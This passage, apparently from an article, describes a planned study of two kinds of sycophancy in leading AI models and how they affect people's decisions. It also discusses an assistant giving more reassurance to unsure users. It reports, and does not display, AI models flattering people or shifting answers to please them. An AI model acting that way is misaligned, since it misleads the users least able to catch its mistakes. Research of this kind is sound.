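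The team plans to measure both kinds in leading models, vary them separately while people seek advice, and see how they affect the quality of people's decisions. It will also ask people how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they noticed. Few earlier experiments combined all of these. The project had no results to report when LaMontagne described it.

An assistant could give more encouragement to an unsure new employee and less to an experienced manager who wants only the facts. But an unsure person may also be the least able to notice a mistake, so the assistant would be most reassuring to the people who most need to check its answers. More encouragement would be safe for them only if the answers stayed the same, which a company could test by asking identical questions at every level of encouragement.
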